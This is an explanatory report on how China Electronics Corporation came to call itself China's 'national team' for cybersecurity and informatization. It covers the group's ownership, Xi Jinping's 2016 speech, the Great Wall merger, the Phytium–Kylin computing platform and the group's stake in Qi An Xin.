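# China Electronics Corporation as China's "national team" for cybersecurity and informatization

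## China Electronics Corporation and the title "national team"

China Electronics Corporation (CEC) is a large electronics group owned by China's central government. Its full Chinese name is 中国电子信息产业集团有限公司, which Chinese writers shorten to 中国电子, "China Electronics". The group makes chips, displays, computers and software. Since about 2016 it has described its mission as being the "national team" (国家队) of cybersecurity and informatization, meaning the company that would supply the Chinese state with processors, operating systems and security products so that the state need not buy them from foreign companies.

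CEC dates from 1989. It was formed from the former Ministry of Electronics Industry in a government restructuring, according to Belt and Road Portal's *China Electronics Corporation* (2016), a profile on a government website. Its owner is the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which acts as shareholder for most of the companies the central government owns. 中国电子's *公司债券半年度报告（2021年）* (2021), a report to bondholders, says that SASAC and two ministries decided in late 2018 to transfer 10 percent of CEC to the national social security fund. SASAC kept the other 90 percent. Both holders are state bodies, and CEC still calls itself solely state-owned in the notes to its 2022 accounts (中国电子, *财务报表附注*).

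CEC is a holding company that does most of its business through subsidiaries. China Daily's *China Electronics Corporation (CEC)* (2019) reports 130,000 employees and 20 affiliated companies, including 14 publicly traded companies that CEC controlled. This matters for any national mission because outside shareholders own part of the firms that have to carry it out. In mid-2021, for instance, CEC held just under 42 percent of China Software (中国软件), one of its main software companies.

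### Where a central enterprise gets its mission

The Communist Party and the state help determine the purpose of a central state-owned enterprise. The party chooses its top leaders, and at CEC, Rui Xiaowu was both chairman and secretary of the party leadership group while the security mission took shape. SASAC approves a list of "main businesses" (主业) for each group and discourages large investments outside it. Each group then writes its own five-year plan to fit the national one.

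The pressure to stay within these limits continues. In December 2025, the state news agency Xinhua (新华社) reported that Xi Jinping, China's leader, had instructed central enterprises to concentrate on their main duties and businesses and to build party leadership into every part of corporate governance. Premier Li Qiang told the heads of the companies to align their work with the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030.

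This gives a company a field to work in and a boss who is accountable for the results, but not the title "national team."

(The main businesses are also narrower than what a group may legally do. CEC's registered scope takes in property development, car parts, clothing and the repair of buildings.)

### What the words mean

The field CEC claims is 网信 (*wangxin*), a contraction of the Chinese for "network security and informatization". Informatization is the spread of information technology through government and the economy. The party and government leadership's *Outline of the National Informatization Development Strategy* (2016), available in English from DigiChina, describes it as "digitization, networking and smartification" and treats it as a condition of modernization. Official usage keeps network security and informatization together, including in the name of the party body that oversees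 the field.

The term 网信 (wangxin) is used very broadly as the name of an industry. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin on the "wangxin industry" from a national engineering centre for industrial-control security (工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心), covers artificial intelligence, semiconductors, data and information security, and its July 2026 news includes AI phones and humanoid robots. A group that makes chips, servers and software can therefore say it belongs to the industry without changing what it makes.

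The term "national team" comes from sport. Chinese journalists use it for any organisation that they see as acting for the state, including the state funds that buy shares when the stock market falls. It is not a legal status, and no agency keeps a list of who holds it. The State Council (China's cabinet) or SASAC could still give the title real weight by using it for a company in an official document. No such document naming CEC has come to light. One may exist, since much of the paperwork between SASAC and its companies is not public, but in the available evidence the title comes from CEC itself and from state media.

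The clearest early use of the title is in a Xinhua report of November 2016 from the Zhuhai air show, in which 胡 and 唐 wrote that CEC had built a lean "national team" for network security. They put the phrase in quotation marks without attributing it to anyone, and both of their interviewees worked for CEC. China Daily's 2019 entry on CEC, in a directory of central enterprises, is more cautious, with the wording "aims to build itself into a national team". This describes a goal, and the indefinite article allows for other national teams.

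Although Xinhua is a state body, its wording is hard to treat as near-official recognition, given how state media covered CEC that year. In June 2016, *China's largest IT company is key to national security* (Fan, 2016), a short China Daily article, gave half its space to the new security mission and half to a stock profile of the company, with 61 second-level subsidiaries, 13 of them publicly listed, and more than 70,000 employees. The Belt and Road Portal's profile gives the same numbers alongside assets and sales from the end of 2006. The World Economic Forum's *China Electronics Corporation*, which has financial figures from the end of 2015, gives 26 second-tier companies, 15 of them publicly listed, and 130,000 employees. Fan therefore seems to have copied company boilerplate that was about ten years old. If that was normal practice, the use of "national team" in a state newspaper is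 good evidence that CEC wanted the title but poor evidence that the state had made any decision about it.

### The security project of 2011

The claim rests on a programme that CEC began in 2011. Xinhua's reporters call it the "information security systems project" (信息安全系统工程), and Fan calls it the "network security systems project". Both articles describe CEC as starting the project itself, in response to "national strategic needs". Neither article mentions a ministry that ordered it, a budget or a completion date.

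The project had three parts, and the first two depend on the difference between a backdoor and a vulnerability. Fu Xingbin, deputy director of CEC's joint research base for secure hardware and software, told Xinhua that a backdoor is code deliberately hidden from the user in a chip or operating system. Whoever put it there can later use it to enter the system, crash it or take its data. A vulnerability is an unintended flaw, and Xinhua's reporters call such flaws unavoidable.

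If the concern is that a foreign manufacturer has hidden something in the processor, the obvious remedy is to stop using that manufacturer's processors. CEC uses "intrinsic security" (本质安全) to mean chips and system software that have no hidden access because a trusted Chinese company designed them. In 2016, nearly all general-purpose computers in China ran on foreign chips and operating systems, and Rui told Xinhua that network security depended critically on the central processor.

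Switching to a Chinese manufacturer does not prevent vulnerabilities, because Chinese programmers also make mistakes. A young operating system with few users may well contain more undiscovered flaws than an old one that attackers and researchers have examined for decades. CEC's second part, "process security" (过程安全), therefore deals with defence while a system is running. Its showpiece in 2016 was an "active defence" platform called White Blood Cell, which CEC compared to an immune system.

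In practice, backdoors and ordinary programming errors are harder to tell apart than the slogans suggest. A competent intelligence service would make its backdoor look like an ordinary error, and an ordinary error is just as useful to an intruder who finds it. Showing who made a chip therefore cannot prove that it has no backdoors. Domestic design changes whom the user has to trust, which is valuable to a government, but it does not remove the need for trust.

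Industrial-control security (工控安全), the third part, covers the computers that run machinery in places like factories and power stations, where an intruder can break equipment as well as steal files. CEC had a unit for this in its 6th Research Institute, which develops and makes products for industrial control and information security, according to EtherCAT Technology Group's *National Computer System Engineering Research Institute of China*. Xinhua names products for the other two parts of the project but none for this one.

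By late 2016 CEC had three processors from its Phytium (飞腾) line, the largest with 64 cores, and an operating system, NeoKylin. Xinhua's reporters ranked NeoKylin first among Chinese brands in the home market, but foreign systems dominated that market. The company said it had put in place the beginnings of a protective system that could "discover, prevent and replace". In Fan's English, the system replaces "potential risks and attacks", which makes little sense. "Replace" presumably referred to foreign equipment. All of these are CEC's own claims, and neither article reports an independent test of them.

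Phytium's designs also show how far the term "intrinsic" applied. In *等保2.0出台在即 网安央企大力度混改*, the stockbroking analysts 陆, 王 and 张 (2019) describe the later FT-2000+ server chip as having 64 cores of Phytium's own design, compatible with ARMv8, an instruction set that belongs to the British company Arm. An instruction set is a specification of the commands a processor can execute, so it cannot contain a hidden circuit. But permission to build on ARMv8 comes from abroad, and Chinese policy calls for technology that is "self-reliant and controllable" (自主可控), meaning that China can make and maintain it without foreign consent.

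### From largest IT company to security supplier

For some years the project had little effect on how others described CEC. In January 2013 中国证券报 (2013), a financial newspaper, printed a takeover disclosure in which a financial adviser described CEC's business. The adviser listed integrated circuits and key components, software, and "high-tech electronics" as the core, followed by phones and other consumer devices, electronic engineering, trade and logistics, and finance. Security appeared only in half a sentence about CEC's contribution to protecting national information security. Either the project, then about two years old, was small beside a group with assets of 145 billion yuan, or CEC did not yet see a reason to advertise it.

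The 2019 China Daily entry reverses the order, putting network security first as the group's core business and capability. According to the same entry, CEC controlled TPV, the world's largest maker of computer monitors, and earned more than a third of its 2016 revenue overseas. Much of its money came from these sources, which is odd for a company whose stated purpose is to free China from dependence on foreigners.

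In its 2021 bond report, for which the directors accept legal liability, CEC uses the older description of itself as China's largest comprehensive state-owned IT group. It lists information security last of five business segments, after displays and integrated circuits, and does not use the phrase "national team" in its account of the business. Bond reports favor dry language, so the omission does not mean CEC had retracted the title, but it does suggest that CEC regarded the phrase as a statement of purpose rather than a fact about the firm that it needed to disclose.

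### The other national team

China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC; 中国电子科技集团有限公司, or 中国电科) also claims the title. It is a separate central enterprise with a confusingly similar name and the same owner. The state formed it in 2002 from research institutes of the former Ministry of Information Industry and the companies those institutes ran, according to CETC's *财务报表附注* (2024).

That origin in laboratories explains most of the difference. Belt and Road Portal's *China Electronics Technology Group Corporation* (2016) places CETC among the ten military industry groups under the central government. China Daily's *China Electronic Technology Group Corporation (CETC)* (2019) lists radar, airborne early warning and electronic warfare as its leading products, with police and e-government systems second. The two groups had similar revenue, 204 billion yuan for CETC in 2017 and 197 billion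 for CEC in 2015. CETC has since grown by taking over the telecommunications group Potevio, which strengthened its position as China's biggest defence electronics company, according to Janes' *CETC starts integrating Potevio*.

The division of labour is loose. CEC also has military customers, and 陆 and colleagues expected the "high-tech electronics" segment in its profiles to gain from defence orders. CETC also works in CEC's chosen field. A 2023 merger notice from the Beijing market regulator (北京市市场监督管理局), *经营者集中简易案件公示表*, lists "wangxin systems" and "network security" among CETC's main segments.

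CETC had also merged several of its institutes into a dedicated cybersecurity company. 陆 and colleagues wrote in a note that, as of 2019, this company had always presented itself as the "national team" of network security. The note's first item covered CEC's purchase of 22.59 percent of Qi An Xin, a large private security firm, for 3.73 billion yuan. Its opening sentence said CEC was building a cybersecurity national team by taking the stake. The analysts did not comment on using the term for both companies.

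The reactions to the purchase come closest to showing how a company gets the title. Rui said that the investment would bring Qi An Xin into the "national team", and Qi An Xin's chairman, Qi Xiangdong, said that his firm was now an official member. Neither man cited a government decision. CEC treated the title as something it already had and could extend to other companies by buying shares in them.

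Investors could estimate what the "national team" title was worth. The analysts calculated that the price CEC paid valued Qi An Xin at about 6.9 times its annual sales, while Westone, the listed security firm in the CETC group, traded at 11.4 times. They argued that Qi An Xin could close much of that gap now that it had a central enterprise behind it. They were recommending shares in Westone and in CEC's China Great Wall at the time, which gave them a strong incentive to interpret the title favorably.

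CETC's cybersecurity business has since taken names that are at least as grand. Westone's stock code now belongs to 电科网安, roughly "CETC Cybersecurity", whose notice to the Shenzhen exchange, *关于控股股东及一致行动人权益变动触及1%暨增持计划进展情况的公告* (2025), gives its controlling shareholder's short name as 中国网安, "China Cybersecurity". SASAC has recently used broader language. *SOEs to focus on core sectors, real economy* (Ren, 2025) reported in December 2025 that SASAC's chairman, Zhang Yuzhuo, had called state-owned enterprises in general a key part of the "national science and technology force", a description that fits CETC as well as CEC.

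## Xi Jinping's 2016 speech and the company's mission in the 13th Five-Year Plan

On 19 April 2016 Xi Jinping addressed a work conference on cybersecurity and informatization in Beijing. His speech had six parts, on subjects from rural broadband to recruiting talent. The third dealt with core technology, which in Chinese policy means technology that other products depend on, such as processors and operating systems. CEC's chairman was using the speech's vocabulary before the end of the year.

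In *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization*, Xi (2016) said that four of the world's ten strongest internet companies were Chinese. But he warned that a company that depends on foreigners for its core components, however large, has built its house on another person's foundation. He called core technology the internet's greatest "vital gate" (命门), a term from Chinese medicine for a point on which life depends, and said that foreign control of it was China's "greatest hidden danger".

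He then named three kinds of core technology: basic technology in common use; "asymmetric" or "trump card" technology, which gives its owner an advantage that rivals cannot easily match; and advanced or disruptive technology. Xi added that China stood at the same starting line as other countries in these areas, which can hardly be true of all three. Processors and operating systems are basic technology, and he had just said that China depended on foreigners for it. The remark makes more sense for new fields in which no country has a settled lead, but CEC's main products were in older fields.

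### What China may import

Xi described two camps. One wanted China to close itself off, start from scratch and abandon foreign technology altogether. The other wanted to build on what foreign companies had already done. He thought both had a point but were too absolute.

His own answer was to sort technology into four classes:

- technology that China can import, provided that it is "secure and controllable"
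- technology that China can import, absorb and improve
- technology that China can develop together with others
- technology that China must develop by its own efforts

The last class covers "the most crucial and the most core technologies". Xi did not assign products to classes, which left companies a lot of room to classify their own. CEC could present a Phytium chip as home-grown, while a strict reader would call it imported technology that a Chinese company had improved, because it uses Arm's instruction set.

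In a sentence of this passage that has attracted attention abroad, Xi said that market exchange does not bring core technology and that money cannot buy it. Doshi, de la Bruyère and colleagues (2021), in *China as a "cyber great power"*, a Brookings Institution study of what Chinese officials tell domestic and foreign audiences, take this to mean that China cannot entrust its networks to market forces. That probably reads too much into the sentence, because the Chinese wording (市场换不来核心技术) more naturally refers to the old practice of giving foreign companies access to the Chinese market in return for technology. Xi was complaining that this trade had not worked. Doshi and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that he was warning about foreign dependence years before the United States restricted Huawei.

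### Products, alliances and who should do the work

Xi said that China had already spent a fair amount on core technology without very clear results. He wanted research to lead to market products and industrial capability, not only reports, articles and prototypes. He accepted that new Chinese products would have faults but said that people should use them anyway, after some vetting, because makers improve products while customers use them.

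This may have been the most valuable passage in the speech for a company like CEC. Few people choose a new operating system because it has little software, so few developers write software for it. A government can break this circle by buying the system while it is still worse than Windows. Xi did not say this explicitly, but later in the speech he asked for government procurement that pays high prices for high quality.

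Xi used American companies as his model of joint strength. He said that leading Chinese companies did not act together as Microsoft, Intel, Google and Apple did, and he singled out the alliance between Microsoft and Intel, often called Wintel. (The English translation has "Wen Tailai", a Chinese nickname for it.) He told the conference that Windows could only run on Intel chips, which was wrong, since AMD had been selling processors for Windows computers for decades. His point about coordination was sounder, because Microsoft and Intel each planned their products around the other's, and software developers wrote for the pair.

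CEC later built its own pair, the PK system, from Phytium processors and the Kylin operating system. In August 2020, its chairman, Rui Xiaowu, argued that China's digital transformation could not go far without a computer ecosystem based on its own intellectual property, according to a trade newspaper report (徐, 2020, *创新构建数字化转型的“安全底座”*).

Xi suggested that the state publish a list of the projects it needs. In the translation, "anyone who has the skill can be appointed to the list", regardless of where they come from. He said state-owned and private companies both had a role and could work together. He also suggested alliances between industry, universities and users, including one for high-end chips, and investment companies through which large firms would support smaller ones.

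### The strategy and the five-year plan

In July 2016 the party and government leadership issued a ten-year informatization strategy that lists integrated circuits, basic software and core components as weak points needing "fundamental breakthroughs". In DigiChina's English version, the goal for 2020 seems to be that key technologies in general reach advanced international levels, but the Chinese text on the same page limits the goal to "some fields" (部分领域). By 2025 the leadership wanted to have fundamentally changed the situation in which others control China's key technologies.

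The strategy sets no numerical target for core technology, so it offers no agreed way to tell whether China has met the 2025 goal. It does set targets for international internet bandwidth, which was to reach 20 terabits per second by 2020 and 48 by 2025, and for spending on information goods and services, which was to rise from 6 trillion yuan in 2020 to 12 trillion in 2025.

The State Council went into more detail in its informatization plan for 2016 to 2020, *“十三五”国家信息化规划* (2016). Much of the section on chips concerns manufacturing. Chipmakers label each generation of their process in nanometres, with smaller numbers generally meaning denser and faster chips. China had reached mass production at 28 nanometres by 2015, and the State Council now wanted production lines at 32/28 and 16/14 nanometres and faster research on 10/7. It also asked for breakthroughs in high-end processors, memory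 chips and electronic design automation (EDA), the software engineers use to lay out chips. The achievements CEC claimed in 2016 were in chip design. The Xinhua article on Phytium does not name the factory that made the processors.

The State Council listed operating systems for cloud computing, smart devices, embedded computers and industrial control. It covered desktop operating systems, where CEC's NeoKylin was competing with Windows, only under general terms such as "basic software".

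The security tasks suited CEC better. They include a review system for important technology products, a register of critical infrastructure, and security testing based on chips and operating systems. The State Council also wanted party and government offices to use "secure and reliable" (安全可靠) technology in their electronic document systems, which is the closest thing in the plan to orders for CEC. The same four characters appear in the name of CEC's joint research base for hardware and software.

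A table of 17 indicators gives the numerical targets for 2020. The plan also reports how China had done against the previous period's targets, which included one for chips: mass production at 32/28 nanometres by 2015. China met it. The new table has no chip target at all, and none for operating systems. Its three indicators for technology and industry are:

| Indicator | 2015 | Target for 2020 |
|---|---|---|
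| Revenue of the information industry | 17.1 trillion yuan | 26.2 trillion yuan |
| Domestic invention patents granted in information technology | 110,000 | 153,000 |
| IT projects as a share of fixed-asset investment | 2.2% | 5% |

All three could rise even if no Chinese processor replaced a foreign one. The State Council called for a detailed list of core technologies to develop, and that list may have had firmer targets. CEC would have had to write its own plan for these years to fit the national one, but it does not appear to have published that plan, so its commitments to its owner for 2020 are unknown.

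### What CEC said

Rui described the security project to Fan in June 2016, about two months after the speech. He said that CEC had made breakthroughs in computers, the internet, industrial control and security services that reached "the international advanced level". A month later, the national leadership set that level as a goal for some fields by 2020. CEC may have reached it four years early, but it seems more likely that the phrase does not mean much. Xinhua's reporters also used it for Phytium's chips in November, and neither article names a foreign product for comparison.

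Fan's article mentions neither Xi's speech nor a national team, but the language had changed by November, when Rui spoke to the reporters 胡 and 唐. He told them that the processor, as a core technology, was the most important 命门 of network security, and that only self-reliant and controllable technology could free China from the control of others. Rui narrowed Xi's use of 命门 from the internet's core technology in general to the component CEC was selling. The reporters also used a driving metaphor close to Xi's. Xi had hoped that China would overtake on a bend, and they wrote that CEC was overtaking by changing lanes, meaning that it would try a different approach instead of following foreign chipmakers step by step.

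The same article offers some evidence of whether CEC's research was leading to products. At the air show, a computer with a Phytium chip played four ultra-high-definition videos at once and opened a 20-megabyte document in 1.5 seconds. This was ordinary performance for a desktop computer in 2016, but the kind an office worker would notice. The article gives no sales figures for Phytium, but it credits CEC with half of the world market for a chip that manages data flow in DDR4 computer memory. If that figure is right, the memory chip was a far better example than Phytium of what Xi was asking for, although few people have heard of it and it did little to reduce China's dependence on foreign processors.

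Another part of the speech fits less well with CEC's idea of "intrinsic security" through trusted Chinese chips. Xi said that no security is absolute and that China should not pursue absolute security regardless of cost, and he rejected the belief that a few security products could keep anyone safe forever. This view is closer to CEC's "process security", the continuous defence of a running system, which got less attention in CEC's publicity than the processor did.

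Xinhua's reporters wrote of a "national team" for network security (网络安全) only. The longer phrase 网信产业国家队, "national team of the cybersecurity and informatization industry", is harder to date because no dated example from these years has turned up. The closest is an English entry in China Daily's directory of April 2019, where CEC "aims" to become a national team in the "network security and information industry". The entry's latest figures are from the end of 2016, so its wording may be a year or two older than the directory. The claim therefore grew from security to the whole industry between late 2016 and early 2019.

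### Whether the speech set the mission

CEC appears to have taken up its mission before Xi's speech in April 2016, although Rui's wording could suggest that Xi assigned it then. CEC began the security project in 2011, before Xi led the party, and the merger of its Great Wall companies was under way by February 2016. On 5 July, 海通证券 (2016), the broker advising on that merger, answered the securities regulator's questions in its *反馈意见回复*. By then the companies already planned to put 6.5 billion yuan into seven projects, including "self-reliant and controllable" infrastructure. The eleven weeks since the speech would have been very little time to design these projects, put them into a merger application and receive the regulator's first questions.

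Doshi and colleagues quote Xi as already saying in February 2014 that China must have its own technology and that it must be strong. In the 2016 speech, he credited the proposal for industry alliances to earlier speakers at the meeting.

The speech most likely changed how CEC described itself. The evidence for this is thin, because it rests mainly on two press articles about four months apart, and Fan's was so short that it could easily have left things out. But Rui is unlikely to have arrived at the term 命门 on his own. The party had chosen him for his job, and he had good reason to present an existing programme in its leader's terms. The speech may also have helped CEC win money and customers, which would matter more than vocabulary, but CEC's statements from these years do not show whether it did.

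### One champion or several

Parts of the speech sound like a case for a single champion. Xi wanted to "concentrate the most powerful forces to act together", and he criticised companies that would rather be the head of a chicken than the tail of a phoenix, meaning that they preferred leading something small to following in something larger. CEC could reasonably present itself as an existing alliance because it had a processor line and an operating system.

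However, the open list of projects suggests that Xi had not already picked a winner. The State Council kept the idea in its plan, as a market-based system of bidding for key technologies, and called for "a large batch" (一大批) of leading companies. It hoped that a number of innovative firms would enter the Fortune Global 500, where CEC was already listed. An annex divides the work among ministries and agencies, and gives SASAC, CEC's owner, a supporting role in building up the industry. The plan does not mention CEC by name or give it a task.

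The Wintel example is also an argument against relying on a single champion. Microsoft and Intel were separate companies that became dominant by selling to almost every computer maker. CEC made computers itself, through Great Wall, so another Chinese computer maker that bought Phytium chips would be buying from a competitor's parent. That wouldn't necessarily prevent a sale (Samsung sells screens to Apple), but it would give the buyer a reason to hesitate, and Xi's argument for alliances depended on many firms building on the same foundation.

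CETC, the other central enterprise that claims the title of national team, did not act as if Xi had chosen CEC. In November 2017 reporters visited CETC to see how state companies were studying Xi's address to that year's party congress. According to China Daily's *Key State tech group gathers force to ensure network security* (2017), Liu Huaisong, president of CETC's subsidiary Taiji Computer, told them that China had a crucial need for breakthroughs in core information technology, such as chips, operating systems and databases.

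## How the group was reorganised, 2016 to 2020

In its biggest restructuring of these years, CEC merged two listed companies it controlled. Great Wall Computer (长城电脑) in Shenzhen made computers and, through a subsidiary, monitors. Great Wall Information (长城信息) in Hunan had projects ranging from bank machines to underwater fibre-optic detection. The securities regulator approved the merger on 2 September 2016, and they exchanged shares in January 2017. CEC kept control of the merged company.

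*中国长城计算机深圳股份有限公司发行A股股份换股合并长城信息产业股份有限公司实施情况暨新增股份上市公告书* (长城电脑, 2017) sets out the terms of the merger between Great Wall Computer and Great Wall Information. Great Wall Computer issued 1,502,165,589 new shares and exchanged them for all the shares of Great Wall Information, which then ceased to exist. The companies had valued Great Wall Information at 24.04 yuan a share and Great Wall Computer at 13.04 yuan. The exchange ratio was therefore 0.5424 (13.04 ÷ 24.04), meaning that 0.5424 of a Great Wall Information share bought one new Great Wall Computer share. An investor with 1,000 Great Wall Information shares received about 1,844 shares of the merged company, worth the same 24,040 yuan at the agreed prices.

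Shareholders who voted against the merger could sell for cash at those prices, but holders of only about 2.2 million shares did so. The exchange cut CEC's direct stake in Great Wall Computer from 55 to 37 percent. Further new shares and purchases on the stock market brought its total holding back up to 41 percent by late February 2017.

The same deal also changed Great Wall Computer's (长城电脑) business. CEC transferred two defence-electronics firms to it: Wuhan Zhongyuan Electronics (中原电子), whose subsidiaries make communications equipment and batteries, and Beijing Shengfeifan (圣非凡), which makes underwater and long-distance communications systems. Great Wall Computer gave CEC its 24.32 percent stake in TPV, the monitor maker, in exchange for 64.94 percent of Zhongyuan, and issued new shares to pay for the rest of Zhongyuan and all of Shengfeifan. The two sides valued the TPV stake at 1.597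 billion yuan, more than its stock-market value but less than its book value, according to Great Wall Computer's *关于对深圳证券交易所重组问询函的回复公告* (2016).

Great Wall Computer (长城电脑) called the merger a major step in CEC's "No. 2 Project" (二号工程). The merged company was to be an important vehicle for CEC's self-reliant and controllable computing and a platform for military and civilian information security. TPV was losing money and did not fit that role.

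TPV brought in all but 3.8 billion of Great Wall Computer's 72.9 billion yuan in revenue in 2015. In the first half of 2017 the merged company, now called China Great Wall (中国长城), reported revenue 87 percent lower than a year earlier and net profit 167 percent higher, at 285 million yuan. The company said in its half-year summary, printed in 中国证券报, that several important replacement projects had begun using Phytium computers in pilot batches. It also credited bitcoin, among other things, for growth in its power-supply business, which was selling to makers of mining machines.

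Shengfeifan missed the profit targets that CEC had guaranteed for 2017 and 2018. As compensation, CEC had to give up shares in China Great Wall, which cancelled 15.9 million of them.

### The 6.5 billion yuan

The merger plan also included a sale of new shares to as many as ten outside investors. The companies first hoped to raise 8 billion yuan and later cut this to 7.358 billion, because SASAC and the defence-industry regulator had requirements about the size of CEC's stake. The whole cut fell on working capital. The seven projects kept their 6.5 billion, which 海通证券 broke down as follows:

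| Project | Total cost (billion yuan) | From the share sale (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reliant and controllable key infrastructure | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Integrated space, air and ground information system | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Marine information security | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Information system for individual soldiers | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Satellite navigation | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dismantling of dangerous explosives | 0.3 | 0.3 |
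| New energy for special equipment | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Haitong Securities (海通证券) classed all seven projects as military-related. Only the first clearly matches CEC's promise to replace foreign computers, and it was to get about a fifth of the money. The defence regulator allowed the companies to keep the expected return on each project secret, but they forecast an after-tax return of 18.81 percent a year for all seven together.

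The share sale almost certainly never took place. The merger did not depend on it, and in January 2017 Great Wall Computer said the sale was not yet complete. 中国长城's *2019年半年度募集资金存放与使用情况专项报告* (2019), an account of money raised from investors, begins with funds inherited from a share sale that Great Wall Information held in 2014.

The number of shares is better evidence. CEC's *中国长城科技集团股份有限公司简式权益变动报告书* (2020), a disclosure about its stake in China Great Wall, gives CEC's past holdings as both share numbers and percentages, so China Great Wall's total can be calculated. The total was about 2,944 million shares in February 2017 and 2,928 million in May 2020. The difference matches the shares cancelled over Shengfeifan. Raising 7.358 billion yuan at the merger price would have added more than 500 million shares.

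The seven projects may still have gone ahead with other money. China Great Wall eventually raised 3.987 billion yuan by selling new shares in a separate offering, according to its *非公开发行A股股票之发行情况报告书暨上市公告书* (2022).

### Phytium and the two Kylins

China Great Wall was supposed to run CEC's controllable computing business, but the merger did not give it Phytium, which designed the processors. CEC's managers presented Phytium as the group's own, and 陆 and colleagues credited CEC with half the market for Chinese processors. Neither said how much of Phytium CEC owned or named the other owners, so it is unclear how firmly CEC controlled the company in these years.

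The National University of Defense Technology, a military university, began developing Kylin in 2001 under a state research programme meant to make China independent of foreign technology. The first versions drew on FreeBSD, a free operating system of American origin. In 2006 an anonymous student compared the core code of the two systems and found them 99.45 percent similar. Later versions used Linux.

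CEC had two Kylin businesses. China Standard Software sold NeoKylin, the system CEC was promoting in 2016, and Tianjin Kylin (天津麒麟) sold Galaxy Kylin (银河麒麟). This was awkward because CEC wanted others to write software for its platform, and a developer might have to test each program on both systems. At the end of 2019, CEC began combining the two businesses into one company, Kylin Software. Version 10 of Kylin was released in August 2020, with a claimed 10,000 compatible hardware and software products.

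The two businesses had little Chinese competition. 陆 and colleagues wrote in 2019 that "the two sides" held more than 90 percent of the market for domestic operating systems, which excludes Windows. The figure probably describes the two Kylin companies. The wording literally refers to CEC and Qi An Xin, but Qi An Xin is a security firm.

### How the PK system works

When a user opens a document on a PK computer, Kylin provides the word processor with the file and some memory. Kylin manages the hardware through small programs called drivers, and the Phytium chip executes the resulting commands. All of this software has to be compiled for the ARMv8 instruction set, which other Arm-compatible processors also use. A program built for an Intel chip will not normally run on a Phytium chip until the developer rebuilds and tests it.

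CEC therefore needed partners as much as it needed a good chip. 陆 and colleagues describe three layers of partners. The bottom layer covers the processor, the operating system and the firmware that starts the machine. The middle layer covers databases, drivers and programming tools, and the top layer covers applications, from office software to games. By May 2019, more than 400 companies and other organisations had joined.

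Lenovo, Inspur and other computer makers launched servers with Phytium chips that month. They were willing to use a processor from the group that owned their competitor Great Wall, an encouraging sign for the kind of alliance Xi had admired in Microsoft and Intel. However, the analysts don't say how many of these servers were shipped. China Construction Bank went further and moved its office system to PK.

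CEC's deputy general manager, Chen Ximing, admitted at the time that PK was still some way behind the best in the world. 陆 and colleagues nevertheless rated Phytium's new server chip at the "international advanced level" (国际先进水平), but only among chips compatible with ARMv8, which excludes the Intel processors CEC was trying to replace.

### The security layer

Rui told an electronics conference in August 2020 that patching each vulnerability after someone finds it was no longer enough to protect computers. CEC had added security mechanisms to PK and called the result PKS. According to 徐, who reported the speech, PKS uses a technology called "trusted computing 3.0" (可信计算3.0).

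In general, trusted computing checks software before it runs. When the machine starts, a protected piece of hardware calculates a digital fingerprint of the firmware and compares it with a stored value. If the two match, the firmware runs and checks the operating system in the same way, and the operating system can then check the programs. If an intruder alters any of this code, its fingerprint changes.

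PKS puts computing and protection side by side in the processor, so the protection need not rely on an operating system that an intruder may already control. 徐 lists protection at the processor, storage control and operating system levels, and repeats CEC's claim that this dual structure was a world first. AMD had been building a separate security processor into its chips for years, so the claim could be true only under a narrower definition than the article gives.

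Fingerprints also do little to protect against vulnerabilities in approved software. A Kylin program with an error still has the correct fingerprint, because the error was there when its maker approved it. PKS may limit what an intruder can do after exploiting the error, but somebody still has to fix it, usually with a patch.

The idea was already present in the group by May 2014, when Great Wall Computer received 20 million yuan of Finance Ministry money, passed on by CEC, for a security system based on trusted computing. This was one of three such grants between 2012 and 2014, worth 165 million yuan in all. The company disclosed them only because CEC wanted to convert the money into shares.

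Neither PK nor PKS removed every foreign element. Phytium needed Arm's permission to use ARMv8 and a factory to make its chips. 陆 and colleagues do not name the factory, but in 2019 the most advanced contract chipmakers were in Taiwan and South Korea. Kylin's dependence on Linux is less serious. A chip designer that loses its factory has to find another, whereas Linux is open source, so a Chinese company can keep and modify its copy even if it loses contact with the developers abroad.

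### What the Qi An Xin stake bought

CEC was stronger in chips and operating systems than in defending computers in use. It entered that business in 2019 by buying 22.59 percent of Qi An Xin for 3.731 billion yuan, which valued the company at about 100 times its annual profit. According to 陆 and colleagues, Qi An Xin served more than 90 percent of central government departments, central enterprises and large banks.

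CEC replaced the internet security company 360 as Qi An Xin's second-largest shareholder, so at least one other shareholder still had more votes. CEC's stake was also below the one-third that guarantees a veto over major decisions under Chinese company law. It could influence Qi An Xin and cooperate with it, but could not run it as a subsidiary.

Rui called such deals "reverse mixed-ownership reform" (反向混改). In these deals, a state company bought into private ones to fill gaps in its own abilities, whereas ordinary mixed-ownership reform brings private investors into a state company. CEC also acquired 文思海辉, which supplies software to banks, and invested in the cloud-computing company EasyStack.

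By December 2020 Qi An Xin had listed in Shanghai and CEC's stake had fallen to 20.26 percent, probably because the company issued new shares in the listing, which diluted existing holdings.

### A holding company inside the holding company

CEC held its stake in Qi An Xin through an investment firm owned by China Electronics Co., Ltd. (中国电子有限公司), a wholly owned CEC subsidiary with a similar name. CEC founded the subsidiary in December 2016 and moved most of its businesses and assets into it over the next four years. On 23 December 2020, CEC agreed to transfer 40.59 percent of China Great Wall (1,188,482,503 shares) to the subsidiary for no payment.

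CEC's stated reasons included supporting Shenzhen, where the subsidiary is registered, and making the subsidiary the "core force and organising platform" (核心力量和组织平台) of the national cybersecurity and informatization industry and a model of mixed ownership for central enterprises. The structure would let CEC sell part of its main business to outside investors while the parent company remained state-owned. At the end of 2020, though, CEC still owned all of the subsidiary, and the transfer did not change who ultimately controlled China Great Wall.

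Besides China Great Wall, CEC reported holding at least 5 percent of 13 listed companies. Eleven were already held through China Electronics Co., Ltd. One of the two exceptions was China Software, through which CEC held its Kylin operating system business. The new platform for the industry would therefore have the Great Wall computers and the Qi An Xin stake, but not the operating system.

### Fewer subsidiaries, much the same businesses

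Published counts of CEC's companies fall from 61 to 26 to 20, but most of this fall came before the Great Wall merger, so the counts do not show steady consolidation during the reorganisation. The count of 61 "second-level subsidiaries" appeared in 2016 but seems to date from about 2006. The World Economic Forum gives 26 "secondary enterprises" beside figures from the end of 2015.

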